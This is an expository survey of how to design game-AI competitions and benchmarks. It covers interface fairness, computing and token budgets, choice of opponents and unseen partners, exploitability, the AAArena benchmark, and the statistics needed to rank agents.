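OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2. Early matches allowed only some of the characters and left out Roshan, a powerful monster that teams often fight over. They also gave each player an indestructible courier to carry items, in place of one vulnerable courier for the whole team. These rules applied to both sides, but the human players had practised the full game, and some of their skills no longer counted. After criticism from players, OpenAI dropped most of the restrictions, though not the one on characters, and in April 2019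 the program beat the world champions. That result supports only the claim that it could beat the best team at a large part of Dota 2.

Full equality is out of reach, but Canaan and colleagues argue against banning whatever gives the machine an edge. Critics could dismiss any method a program uses as mere calculation and exclude it, so no program could ever count as playing well.

Justesen and colleagues (2019), in *When Are We Done with Games?*, offer a more practical standard. They treat both competitors as black boxes and ask only whether the two perceive the game and act in it on similar terms. Differences in practice, knowledge and computing power therefore do not make a contest unfair. Canaan and colleagues' account of human sport partly supports this, since people usually regard differences in knowledge, calculation and nerve between human players as part of their skill.

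The narrower standard is still demanding. Justesen and colleagues applied it in 2019 and concluded that AI had not yet mastered StarCraft II or Dota 2, because the programs had beaten top professionals only in restricted versions of the games and in limited kinds of competition. But an organiser can meet this standard by changing the rules and the interface, and can then find out who plays better, though not how efficiently the two sides learn. Madan quotes DeepMind's figure that each AlphaStar agent experienced up to 200 years of play in training, and restricting an agent's camera or clicking doesn't change that amount.

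## Setting time, memory and training budgets

Most agents play better with more time to compute, so organisers have to decide how much computation each agent may use. They usually set a time limit, but the limits vary widely. An agent in General Video Game AI has 40 milliseconds to choose a move, while a language model in Game Arena's poker contest has an hour.

| Contest | Time | Memory and hardware |
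|---|---|---|
| General Video Game AI, planning track | 1 second to set up, then 40 ms a move | Organisers' server with 4 GB |
| Legends of Code and Magic on CodinGame, 2018 | 100 ms a battle turn; 30 seconds a game for all agents together | One core, 768 MB, no graphics processor |
| Legends of Code and Magic, 2022 | 4 seconds for deck building, then 200 ms a turn | 256 MB, no graphics processor |
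| Tales of Tribute | 10 seconds a turn | 256 MB |
| Hearthstone AI Competition | 30 seconds a turn (60 in the organisers' 2019 paper) | – |
| Pokémon card challenge, 2026 | 10 minutes per player for the whole match | – |
| Game Arena poker | 60 minutes an action | The model providers' own machines |

### Limits on a move, a turn or a match

A limit on each move gives every agent the same time for every decision, so agents can't save time on easy moves for hard ones. If a turn consists of several actions, an agent can gain time by splitting its turn into more of them. A limit on the whole turn, as in Tales of Tribute, removes that incentive. Under either limit, an agent may gain time by computing in the background during its opponent's turn, unless the referee suspends its process.

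A single clock for the whole match lets agents spend more time on the moves that matter most, but the result then depends partly on how well they divide their time. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, measured this effect in Go and in Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board. Their clock lost one tick for every simulation an agent ran. All the agents used the same trained network and tree search, and differed only in how many simulations they ran at each move. Some always ran the same number. An agent that ran 128 per move could complete only two full searches on the shortest clock, which had 300 ticks. Another agent learned to choose the number from the position and the time left. Averaged over five clock lengths, it scored 0.58 in Hex and 0.59 in Go, compared with 0.43 and 0.51 for the best fixed number.

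The penalty for overrunning also affects what a contest tests. In these experiments, an agent that ran out of time played on without search. Muppidi and colleagues chose this rule because they found the task too easy when an agent only had to avoid running out of time. In the Pokémon Trading Card Game AI Battle Challenge, a player who uses up their ten minutes loses the match. A fast agent in a bad position may then win by prolonging the game until its opponent runs out of time.

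General Video Game AI has a milder penalty for small delays. According to Perez and colleagues, an agent's character does nothing if its answer takes between 40 and 50 milliseconds, and the agent is out of that game if it takes more than 50. A brief server delay therefore doesn't necessarily put an agent out of the game. Entrants still have a reason to stop early, though an agent that always stops at 35 milliseconds gives up an eighth of its time.

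Memory limits mainly affect agents that store large search trees or neural networks. At four bytes per parameter, 256 MB would hold a network of at most 64 million parameters, with no room for the program itself. Organisers have to enforce the limit they announce. Kowalski and Miernik set theirs at 256 MB but disqualified only agents that used 1,024 MB or more, so an entrant who stayed within the announced limit could have been at a disadvantage.

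### Counting simulator calls

When the organiser supplies a forward model, it can limit how many times an agent calls the model instead of limiting the agent's computing time. Researchers often do this in experiments with General Video Game AI, because a fixed number of calls allows the same amount of search on any computer. It also makes the amount of search more even across games. According to *Shallow decision-making analysis in General Video Game Playing* (2018), the number of calls that fit into 40 milliseconds ranges from hundreds to thousands, depending on the game.

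No fixed number of calls corresponds to a given time limit. That paper allowed 700 calls, the average that one agent managed in 40 milliseconds, while *Statistical Tree-based Population Seeding for Rolling Horizon EAs* (2020) treats 900 calls as equivalent to 40 milliseconds. Their results are therefore not strictly comparable, even though both budgets represent the same contest rule.

A limit on the number of simulator calls is easy to enforce, since the referee can refuse further calls. But it doesn't limit any other computation. An agent could run a huge neural network on every simulated position, or use its own simulator, whose calls the referee doesn't count.

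The choice between limiting time and limiting calls could have mattered in Legends of Code and Magic. For the second academic contest of 2019, an entrant submitted ProphetCoac, a version of Coac, which had won the first contest. ProphetCoac also predicted the opponent's hand from the cards offered in the draft, to try to reduce the number of replies it had to search. It won 87.84 per cent of its games, compared with 89.88 per cent for the original. Kowalski and Miernik think it most likely did worse because the prediction left less time for search.

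Under a limit on simulated moves, the prediction would not have counted towards the limit, and ProphetCoac might have come first. This contest could not have used such a limit because entrants wrote their own simulators. The gap is only two percentage points, and bad predictions could explain it as well as the time spent on prediction could. Running both agents again with twice the time would help show which explanation is right.

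### How much the budget changes the results

*Investigating Vanilla MCTS Scaling on the GVG-AI Game Corpus* (Nelson, 2016) tested whether the General Video Game AI contest was hard only because agents had so little time. Nelson ran the organisers' baseline tree search on 62 games and varied the number of simulated lines of play from 1 to 1,024 per move. The contest's limit of 40 milliseconds per move allowed about 30. Simulating more lines than that increased the win rate from about 22 to 26 per cent, with no further improvement after 256 lines.

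Extra time changed how the baseline lost. With the largest budgets, it avoided being killed or otherwise losing early in 78 per cent of games, but it often failed to reach the goal before the game ended. The size of the budget made a clear difference in only about a dozen of the 62 games. The organisers could therefore have allowed much more time without this baseline dominating the contest.

Some methods may gain more from extra time than others, so a longer limit can change the agents' ranking. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that adjust their own settings during play. These agents struggle to improve within 40 milliseconds a move and are better suited to longer limits. In General Game Playing, extra time may favour plain search over agents with added knowledge of the game. *GGP with Advanced Reasoning and Board Knowledge Discovery* (2014)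 points out that search approaches perfect play as time increases, so imprecise knowledge becomes less useful and may eventually make an agent play worse.

An organiser should therefore test the baselines at the time limit the contest will use. Kowalski and colleagues allowed 30 seconds a turn in the trial tournament for their Tales of Tribute agents, although the competition's limit was ten. The tree-search agent finished less than two percentage points ahead of the agent using hand-written rules. If the tree search was using all 30 seconds, the order might well be different at ten, since the rule-based agent needs hardly any time.

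The effect can be much larger for language models, which reason by writing text. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested models on a team game in which players have to deal with a changing bomb. One model, Qwen-3.8-Flash, played the same 216 games at three reasoning settings. It succeeded in 20.4 per cent of them with reasoning switched off, 30.6 per cent with reasoning capped at 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 59.7 per cent with no cap. The last figure was higher than the main results of all but two of the other models, though some of those might also have improved with more reasoning.

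With capped reasoning, 41 games ended because time ran out, compared with 75 with no reasoning, but games lost through wrong actions rose from 97 to 109. The model acted more often but not more accurately, and only uncapped reasoning produced a large improvement.

### Pausing the game or letting it run

In a real-time game, the organiser can pause the action while a model computes its response. Pausing lets the organiser test slow models, but it removes speed from the comparison. In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response and outperformed Jev, a faster model, in five of six types of game when the games were paused. In a live game, a response that slow may arrive too late to be useful.

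*Orak* (2025) compares paused and real-time play in StarCraft. With the game paused, all three models tested got perfect results at the easy level. In real time, only GPT-4o did, taking 27.2 seconds per step. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 99.2 seconds and GPT-4o mini took 19.6, so the fastest model did not do best. At the hard level, every model scored zero in real time, so the results could not be used to rank them. *ROAR* (2026) found that real-time play lowered every model's average score in a set of shooting games and also changed the models' relative advantages.

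A live clock also favours small programs built for one game. In *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026), a small network trained for the shooting game Doom took 31 milliseconds per decision, while the language models took between 0.6 and 13.3 seconds. Organisers should pause the game during each decision if they want to measure how well models plan, but let it run if they want to find out whether models could control something that keeps moving.

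### Hardware and parallel matches

A time limit gives agents equal computing power only if they run on the same kind of machine under the same load. The Tales of Tribute simulator, for example, ran 3.4 times as fast on one processor as on another. An agent tuned on the faster processor could therefore complete less than a third as much search on the slower one. The organisers of General Video Game AI ran all entries on one dedicated server, one at a time.

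Hardware speed can also determine whether an agent meets its deadlines. Muppidi and colleagues tested their agents on live versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, using three classes of graphics processor. Agents running on the two faster classes rarely missed a deadline, but those on the slowest often did at the highest frame rates.

Running games one at a time is slow, so organisers often run many in parallel. Programs on the same computer then share its processor and memory, and an agent may search less when others are running. If an organiser plays all of agent A's games against B while the machine is quiet, and all of A's games against C while it is busy, A gets more search time against B. Kowalski and Miernik recommend interleaving the runs, which here means alternating between the two pairings so that both are played in quiet and busy periods.

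A busy machine makes an agent that searches play worse but doesn't affect one that follows simple rules, and interleaving doesn't correct this. Leaving some processor cores idle reduces the problem. The referee can also measure processor time, which counts only the time a program is running, though programs that share memory can still slow each other down.

Something besides its opponents seems to have affected ProphetCoac's later results. Its win rate fell from 87.84 per cent in 2019 to 58.62 at the first contest of 2020. The number of opponents rose from ten to twelve, of which nine were unchanged, two were new and one was an updated Coac. If ProphetCoac had lost every game to those three but repeated its earlier results against the other nine, it would still have won about 65 per cent. A slower or busier machine is one possible cause. But Coac also relied on search and still won 86 per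 cent, so a general slowdown can't be the whole explanation unless ProphetCoac was much more sensitive to it.

### Training and engineering effort

Limits on time and memory during play do not restrict training, so an entrant can train a network on any number of graphics processors and then submit a program that runs within the limits. This is reasonable if the organiser wants the strongest possible agent, but if the aim is to find the best learning method, a large training budget may hide a method's weakness.

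The learning track of General Video Game AI tried both limited and unlimited training time. Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that in 2017 each agent had five minutes to learn the first three levels of each game, and the organisers then tested it on the other two. In 2018, entrants could train for as long as they liked, on any hardware, using two levels from each of three games. The organisers kept each game's other three levels secret.

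Only two entries arrived in 2018, both from the same group, so we can't tell from the contests which rule produces better agents. But results from DQN, a neural network that the organisers provided as a sample agent, showed a risk of unlimited training. In one game, DQN scored 61.5 on a secret level that closely resembled a training level, but −1 and 0.3 on the other two secret levels. An agent that could search with a forward model scored 41.7, 48.6 and 3.1 on the same three levels.

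To enforce a training limit, the organiser has to run the training, which can take a lot of machine time. Ten entries that each trained for 60 hours, as Huang and colleagues' microRTS agent did, would occupy one machine for 25 days. The organiser would also have to check that entrants hadn't hidden an already trained network in their code. Organisers could instead ask entrants to report their training time and hardware, which takes less work. *General Board Game Playing for Education and Research* (2019) lists training time as a separate objective for contests, which would let organisers compare entries on it as well as on playing strength.

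Engineering effort is even harder to equalise. A deadline gives every team the same number of weeks, but a company can assign several engineers while a student works alone. When a language model writes the program, the organiser can limit development directly, for example by capping the number of edits or test matches.

### Tokens, money and cost

A time limit means little for a language model that runs on its provider's machines. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives the example of o3, an OpenAI model that generated many solutions to a problem in parallel and chose among them, so its submission time depended on how many graphics processors were available. Programming contests award more points for faster answers, so OpenAI estimated o3's scores from the typical scores of people who had solved the same problems, rather than from its actual speed.

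A token cap doesn't depend on the number of processors, but a large model does more computation per token than a small one. A provider can also get round a cap on each answer by generating several answers at once and returning the best. A model that reaches the cap before it finishes reasoning may return no move, and the harness then has to treat this as an illegal answer or let the model try again.

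A spending limit restricts both the use of larger models and the number of parallel attempts. However, providers set the prices, so a price cut would let the same model on the same hardware run for longer in the next contest.

Game Arena runs each model at its provider's default reasoning settings and publishes token counts and costs beside the scores. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use the scores and costs to draw a cost-performance frontier for each game. A model is on the frontier if no other model plays better for the same price or less. In Werewolf, three models are on the frontier. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning is the cheapest, Gemini 3 Flash Preview plays much better for a little more money, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview is the strongest and most expensive.

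The frontiers for both versions of chess are broadly similar to this one, but the poker frontier is quite different. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first in Werewolf and standard chess, but in poker it lost 15.2 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. Gemini 3 Flash Preview won 5.5 per 100 hands, and GPT-5.2, which came fourth at chess, won 46.6. If Flash is also cheaper than Pro in poker, there is no reason to pay for Pro there. Someone who chose a model for its value for money at chess could therefore get one that loses at poker.

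If organisers publish each model's costs, readers can see whether it won by spending more, and the models don't all need the same budget. This works best when the organiser also tests each agent at several budgets, since a result at one budget doesn't show how the agent would do with a larger one. *General Board Game Playing for Education and Research* suggests plotting win rate against the time allowed. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that build prediction models from tables of data, uses time limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds because producing a quick first solution and improving it are different abilities.

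Cost figures need as much context as scores do. Game Arena gives the cost per turn for chess and poker, which doesn't show the extra cost of a model whose games last longer. Cost also depends on the harness. GPT-6 Astra's maximum-effort run on ARC-AGI-3 cost less and scored higher with the harness that preserved its reasoning.

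## Choosing opponents and testing against unseen ones

An agent's win rate depends on its opponents, so it can change while the agent stays the same. Baseline2, the baseline whose results differed so much between the two 2020 editions of Legends of Code and Magic, took part in five successive editions, and Kowalski and Miernik list its results.

| Edition | Agents | Changes in the field | Baseline2's win rate |
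|---|---|---|---|
| First of 2019 | 8 | Six entries and two baselines | 37.04% |
| Second of 2019 | 11 | Three new entries | 32.24% |
| First of 2020 | 13 | Two new entries and one update | 28.20% |
| Second of 2020 | 6 | Eight older entries left out, one new entry | 16.70% |
| 2021 | 11 | Five new agents, three of them weak | 21.83% |

In a round robin, the average win rate is always 50 per cent, because every win is another agent's loss. An agent's win rate therefore falls when strong entries join or weak ones leave. Even Baseline2's 16.70 per cent overstates how well it did against the other four agents, because its fifth opponent was the other baseline. Together, the two baselines won only 6 per cent of their games against those four.

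Changing the field of opponents in 2020 also changed the winner. Coac won the first contest that year with 86 per cent, ahead of Chad with 79. In the second, Coac fell to 75 per cent and Chad took first place with 80, although neither entrant had submitted a new version. Coac had probably been better than Chad at beating the older agents, and those games no longer counted.

### Four sources of opponents

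| Design | Opponents | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | All the other entries | The organiser doesn't have to supply any | Scores depend on who enters |
| Ladder | Whoever is competing at the time | Entrants get constant feedback | The opposition changes from day to day |
| Frozen pool | A fixed set of programs | Scores from different dates are comparable | Entrants can tune their agents to the pool |
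| Held-out opponents | Programs that entrants haven't seen | The result shows how agents cope with strangers | The organiser needs new opponents each time |

A round robin suits a small contest but takes too long with many entries, so some organisers combine designs. *Ms. Pac-Man Versus Ghost Team CIG 2016 Competition* (2016) describes a plan to use a round robin while there were few entries and switch to a ladder if it became too slow. The ten best Ms. Pac-Man programs and the ten best ghost teams would then play a full round robin to decide the result.

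A round robin also gives extra weight to any style of play that several entries share. In the 2021 edition of Legends of Code and Magic, two versions of one agent, DrainPower, finished first and second. Any agent that was particularly weak against DrainPower lost points to both versions.

A frozen pool removes these effects, because a new entry changes nobody else's score. This makes it well suited to measuring progress over several years. But the programs in it can't respond to a new strategy as human entrants would, and once several agents beat all of them, the pool can no longer rank those agents. Entrants who can test against the pool may also learn its particular mistakes. Held-out opponents are a check on this, and cooperative games show most clearly why they matter.

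### Unfamiliar partners in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so that each sees every hand except their own. They try to play cards of five colours, each in order from 1 to 5, scoring a point per card, up to 25. They can communicate only through a limited supply of hints, such as "these two cards are yellow". Experienced players use conventions that give a hint more than its literal meaning, and these fail when only one partner knows them. For example, if some of the 1s are already on the table, "your leftmost card is a 2" usually means that the card is safe to play.

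The 2018 Hanabi competition therefore had one track where each agent played with copies of itself and another where it played with agents the organisers had not disclosed. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019), by the runners-up, Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, reports the results.

| Agent | Score with copies of itself | Score with undisclosed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Winner (tree search) | 20.57 | 13.28 |
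| Runner-up (rules chosen by an evolutionary algorithm) | 17.52 | 12.85 |

Both agents did much worse with unfamiliar partners, and the winner's lead shrank from about three points to less than half a point. Some of the partners were probably bad players, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the drop in scores. *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition* (2018) reports that a published pool of partners included agents designed to play badly, which averaged around 5 points. The organisers used a similar pool. They could have separated the two causes by also publishing each partner's score when playing with copies of itself.

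Canaan and colleagues also describe an experiment in which several agents that had learned the game separately scored 20 to 22 points with copies of themselves but only 0 to 5 with one another. All of them could play well, so the lower scores must have come from incompatible conventions.

The winning agent handled unfamiliar partners by keeping models of several sample agents and estimating which one its current partner most resembled. In 2019 the organisers added a track in which agents play repeated games with the same partners, giving each agent more time to adapt.

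If the organisers keep the partners secret, other researchers can't reproduce the results until the pool is published, and then it is no longer secret. Canaan and colleagues prefer to publish a program that generates new partners for each test. Their program sorts agents by how often they give hints and how sure they are before playing a card, divides each scale into 20 steps, and searches for the best agent in each of the 400 combinations, which gives a pool with varied habits. The program must also produce different agents each time it runs, or an entrant could prepare a reply to every partner in advance.

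### Unseen populations in Melting Pot

The 2023 Melting Pot contest used four games in which the players' interests only partly overlap. In one, Clean Up, players want to collect apples, but some have to spend time cleaning a river for everyone's benefit. Entrants could train their agents in these games as much as they liked. The final mixed the agents with bots they had not encountered in training. The entrant's agents were the majority in some scenarios, while in others a few of them joined a group of bots with its own conventions, such as taking turns to clean.

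*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers revealed the scenarios in stages. Entrants first had 22 public scenarios and the bots' code. They then had ten days to submit agents, see their scores on 12 secret scenarios and revise the agents. The final used 51 secret scenarios, including those 12. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the organisers' best baseline.

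The winning team wrote separate rules by hand for each game. In a game about claiming territory, its agents began with a fixed sequence of moves. If a neighbouring player didn't make the same moves, the agents treated it as one of the organisers' bots and attacked it when they could reach it. They could therefore do well without understanding how a particular unfamiliar player behaved.

This worked because the score counted only the returns of the entrant's own agents. Trivedi and colleagues found that the bots often did badly in games with high-scoring teams. In one recorded game, two of an entrant's agents killed the only bot and then divided up the territory. The organisers concluded that future contests should also measure how the other players fare. They also suspected the final scenarios had been too similar to the public ones.

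*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the results using labels for the social abilities each scenario was meant to require. The highest-scoring entries did especially well in scenarios that needed none of these abilities, while some lower-scoring entries seemed better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The evidence on individual abilities is thin because some labels apply to only a few scenarios, but it fits what the winning team did. Testing with unseen partners measures cooperation only if the scenarios require it and the scoring rewards it.

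The practice phase was another weakness because it had already given entrants scores on 12 of the 51 final scenarios. Publishing separate results for the other 39 would have taken no extra effort and would have shown how much that feedback had helped the agents.

The contest's 2024 successor was for agents based on language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report that 25 teams submitted agents for written scenarios such as haggling over prices or organising a strike. All the agents used the same small language model, so teams competed only on the code around it. The organisers tested them on 14 held-out scenarios, and the best entries then played with one another. Several participants said their agents had scored markedly higher during development. Smith and colleagues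 think the agents may have been fitted too closely to the practice scenarios.

Having the finalists play each other is an easy way to give them unfamiliar partners, since no team has seen another's finished agent. The final result then depends on who else qualified, as in any round robin. A contest that relies on the organisers' own bots needs new ones from time to time, and *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) proposes building them from the latest learning agents.

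### Winning without being hard to beat

Held-out opponents show how an agent does against strangers who weren't designed to beat it. A harder test is to look for the opponent that does best against this particular agent, which game theorists call a best response. An agent's exploitability is how much a best response can win against it. In a game with equal chances, one can write this as

exploitability of *A* = (highest win rate that any opponent can achieve against *A*) − 50 per cent.

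An agent with zero exploitability loses at most half its games on average against any opponent. Two such agents playing each other are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Exploitability and tournament results can give opposite rankings. Suppose ten programs enter a rock-paper-scissors contest in which a draw counts as half a win. One always plays rock, six always play scissors, two always play paper, and one chooses randomly among the three moves with equal probability. The rock player wins the round robin with a score of 72 per cent, even though anyone who knows its strategy can beat it every time. The random player is the only one nobody can exploit, but it scores 50 per cent. It comes eighth, behind the rock player and all six scissors players, because it never takes advantage of weak opponents.

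ByteRL won 84 per cent of its games in the 2022 edition of Legends of Code and Magic, but it still had weaknesses. *Mastering Strategy Card Game (Legends of Code and Magic) via End-to-End Policy* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how its developers aimed for a Nash equilibrium by training each new version against a mixture of all the earlier ones, with double weight on the latest. In theory, this converges to an equilibrium if every step finds the right response to the mixture. In a game this large, a neural network can only approximate that response.

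Haluška and Schmid tested how exploitable ByteRL was. They recorded more than 125,000 matches between two copies of it and trained a small network to imitate its moves. This network already won 42.4 per cent of its games against ByteRL. They then trained it further by having it play ByteRL repeatedly and learn from the results. ByteRL no longer changed, so it was in effect a fixed part of the game.

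The contest generated new cards for each match, but the experiment limited the number of card sets. ByteRL also built the decks for both sides, so the results apply only to the battle.

| Number of card sets | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against ByteRL, starting from the imitation | 90.4% | 82.2% | 80.3% | 80.1% | 73.4% | 54.2% |
| Win rate against ByteRL, starting from an untrained network | 81.2% | 78.0% | 81.2% | 72.0% | 53.3% | 41.8% |

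The win rate of about 90 per cent that Rubin cites is for the easiest condition, with only 32 card sets. With 1,024 sets, the trained opponent won 54.2 per cent of about 500 test games, which is barely distinguishable from an even result. The contest didn't limit the number of sets, so this experiment doesn't show that an entrant could have beaten ByteRL there by a wide margin.

Testing an agent against a trained opponent shows only the minimum extent to which the agent can be exploited, because a better-trained opponent might beat it more often. Haluška and Schmid stopped each run after 1,000 rounds of training, or earlier if the opponent was winning more than 75 per cent of its games. The opponent's lower win rate with more card sets could mean that ByteRL's mistakes are specific to certain cards, or that the opponent needed more training to learn so many sets.

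The study does establish that ByteRL made systematic mistakes that its rivals in 2022 hadn't exploited. Those entrants had written their agents without access to ByteRL, and there was no later edition in which to try again. An organiser could add this test to the final by training an opponent against each leading entry, using the same computing budget each time. Publishing the trained opponents' win rates beside the ranking would show which finalists are easy to exploit. The win rates would be comparable only between agents tested with the same training method and budget.

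### AAArena's archive of human programs

Each year Tsinghua University runs a programming contest with a new game. In October 2026 a team from the university turned 12 of the past games into AAArena, a benchmark for language models that write game-playing programs. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark. The opponents are a fixed pool of 1,920 programs that people wrote for the original contests.

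A model receives the rules, the programming tools, the ranking of the human-written programs and the code of the program ranked 40th. It can then test its own program in 128 matches against opponents of its choice, with full replays, and in 16 evaluations against the whole pool for that game. Each evaluation returns a rating, a rank and the result against every opponent. A run ends early if its program reaches first place.

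In one run, the model GLM-5.3 worked on a program for *Dorado*, a game about mining gold and training heroes to attack the enemy base. It used replays to identify that the program was sending several heroes to the same mine with no added benefit. After it corrected this and tracked when mines were open, the program reached 14th place. Concentrating upgrades on two heroes raised it to third, and it eventually finished second out of more than 300.

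Of the seven models tested, Opus 5.5 reached first place in six games, GPT6-sol and GLM-5.3 in four each, Qwen 3.8 in three, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in two each, and LongCat 2.0 in one. Opus worked in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, while the others used OpenAI's Codex, so its lead may partly reflect the tool. The models also used different amounts of computation, from 260 million tokens for GPT6-sol to 1,454 million for Qwen 3.8.

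Yang and colleagues compared the length of different games' rules by rewriting them in the same formal language and counting the elements. Chess has 1,551 elements and Go has 501.

| Game | Rule length | Human programs | Opus 5.5's rank | Models in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 1,127 | 44 | 1 | 4 |
| SnakeGo | 1,538 | 141 | 1 | 1 |
| Rollman | 1,539 | 64 | 1 | 7 |
| MoneCraft | 1,823 | 112 | 1 | 3 |
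| AntWar | 2,160 | 114 | 5 | 0 |
| LostSpace | 2,297 | 111 | 1 | 1 |
| AquaWar | 2,531 | 170 | 1 | 6 |
| Generals | 2,683 | 197 | 10 | 0 |
| Dorado | 4,241 | 323 | 2 | 0 |
| Miracle | 4,391 | 253 | 6 | 0 |
| LOTA | 4,513 | 200 | 15 | 0 |
| AntWar2 | 6,368 | 191 | 5 | 0 |

At least one model reached first place in five of the six games with the shortest rules, but in only one of the six with the longest. Yang and colleagues suggest that models have trouble turning complex rules into good programs. But the six games with the shortest rules also have the fewest human programs, so the number of human programs predicts success equally well. First place is harder to reach in a bigger pool. In *Dorado*, for example, only one of the 323 programs was rated higher than Opus's. A random selection of 44 programs, as many as *Pacman* has, would leave that one out 86 per cent of the time. Repeating the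 analysis with pools of equal size would help separate the two explanations.

More feedback made only a modest difference in the hard games. When the team tripled both budgets for GLM-5.3 in four of them, the model rose from 26th to 19th in *Miracle* and from 9th to 6th in *AntWar2*, but its best results in *Generals* and *LOTA* didn't change.

The choice of practice opponents may matter too. In three games, GLM-5.3 did worst when it could practise only against the top four programs, perhaps because it learned little from heavy defeats. But results varied a lot between runs. Two tests on *Pacman* with apparently identical settings gave ratings of 2,097 and 2,704, the difference between fourth place and first. Most of the differences between practice methods were smaller than this gap.

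### The best of sixteen evaluations

AAArena scores a run by the highest rating from any of its full evaluations. This lets a model experiment without losing credit for an earlier, better program, but it also rewards luck. Suppose 16 equally strong entries are each evaluated once, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 30 Elo points. The highest rating will be about 53 points too high on average, because the expected maximum of 16 such errors is 1.77 standard deviations.

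The same applies when one program has 16 evaluations. An error of this size is plausible, since an agent that wins 80 per cent of 200 games against opponents that are as strong as each other has a rating uncertain by about 31 points. The actual bias in AAArena is probably different, because a model's successive programs aren't equally strong. If one is far better than the rest, luck has little effect on which one gets the highest rating.

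Ending the run when a program reaches first place makes luck matter more for programs close to the top. Suppose a program is truly 30 points short of first place and its ratings have the same random error. It would come first in a single evaluation 16 per cent of the time, but in at least one of 16 evaluations 94 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues ran each test three times and reported the median, which protects against one unusual run but doesn't remove this bias, because each run's score is already the best of several attempts.

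Evaluating the chosen program again on the same pool would remove the benefit of a lucky rating, but it would not show whether the model had tuned the program to those opponents. After each full evaluation, the model learns which opponents beat its program, and it can request replays of those games and write code to counter those opponents. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore don't measure performance against unseen opponents.

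A held-out second pool would address both problems. The organiser could divide the human programs for each game in two, use one half for all feedback, and test only the final program on the other half. Because the model would have chosen that program before the second test, earlier luck couldn't raise the new rating. Retesting the program on the first half would show the cause of any decline. If a program's best rating was 2,200, and it then scored 2,150 on the retest and 2,050 against the second pool, about 50 points of the decline came from luck and another 100 probably came from tuning to known opponents.

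The organiser would have to put all of one person's programs in the same half, because some people submitted several related versions. The two halves would also need similar strength and a common rating scale. In *Pacman*, each half would have only 22 programs, so the new rating would be less precise. Most of the other games have more than 100 programs, enough for a useful second pool.

Even then, a model that placed first might not have won the original contest. The human entrants faced rivals who were also improving their programs, while the archived programs do not change. To test whether a model can keep up with opponents who adapt, an organiser would need to let both sides revise their programs between rounds, as *CodeClash* does.

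## How many games to play and how to turn results into a ranking

An agent that wins 24 of 40 games against an opponent may well be the better player, but the evidence is weak, because two equally strong agents would produce a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, about 27 per cent of the time. The organiser has to decide how many games to play. The organiser also has to choose how to combine the results, because different methods can rank the same agents differently.

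### How many games a comparison needs

By chance, an agent's win rate in a contest will differ from the one it would have over an endless series of games. The standard error gives the typical size of this difference:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the win rate and *n* is the number of independent games. For an even win rate over 40 games, it is 7.9 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 15 points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many.

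Organisers can also work backwards from the smallest difference they want to detect. Suppose they accept a 5 per cent risk of declaring a difference between equal agents, and want an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real one. The number of games they need is then about

((0.98 + 0.84√(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5))².

| Stronger agent's true win rate | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 30 |
| 60% | 190 |
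| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

A few dozen games are enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one, but separating closely matched agents takes far more. In the 2021 edition of Legends of Code and Magic, the two versions of DrainPower won 78.72 and 77.96 per cent of their games. Each would have needed to play roughly 23,000 independent games for a gap that small to be statistically clear.

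An agent's average over all its opponents is more certain than its result against any one of them. In Game Arena's chess contest, which tested models available in February 2026, each of eleven models played 40 games against every other. With 400 games per model, the uncertainty in a model's average score is at most about 5 percentage points either way, compared with up to 15 for a single pairing. Even if all the models had been equally strong, testing each of the 55 pairings separately would have produced two or three "significant" differences by chance.

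### Shared, repeated and mirrored seeds

Playing more games takes more computation, so organisers also try to reduce the luck in each one. Kowalski and Miernik used the same random seeds for every pair of agents in Legends of Code and Magic, so no agent could get a better average from a luckier set of cards. They played each seed ten times because many agents also make random choices.

Repeated games on one seed are not independent, however. Kowalski and Miernik point out that two deterministic agents would get the same result in all ten games on a seed. If an organiser plays 100 seeds ten times each and counts 1,000 independent games, the confidence interval for a 50% win rate is ±3.1 percentage points. If the agents are deterministic, only 100 of those games are different, so the correct interval is ±9.8 points.

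Most agents fall between these extremes. If *m* games on the same seed have a correlation of *r*, then *n* games give as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With ten games per seed and a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 games are equivalent to 270 independent games, and the interval is 6 points either way. The organiser can account for this correlation by averaging the games on each seed first and calculating the standard error from those averages. For the same number of games, new seeds give more information than repeats. Repeats are more useful when starting positions are scarce, for example when someone has to design each map by hand.

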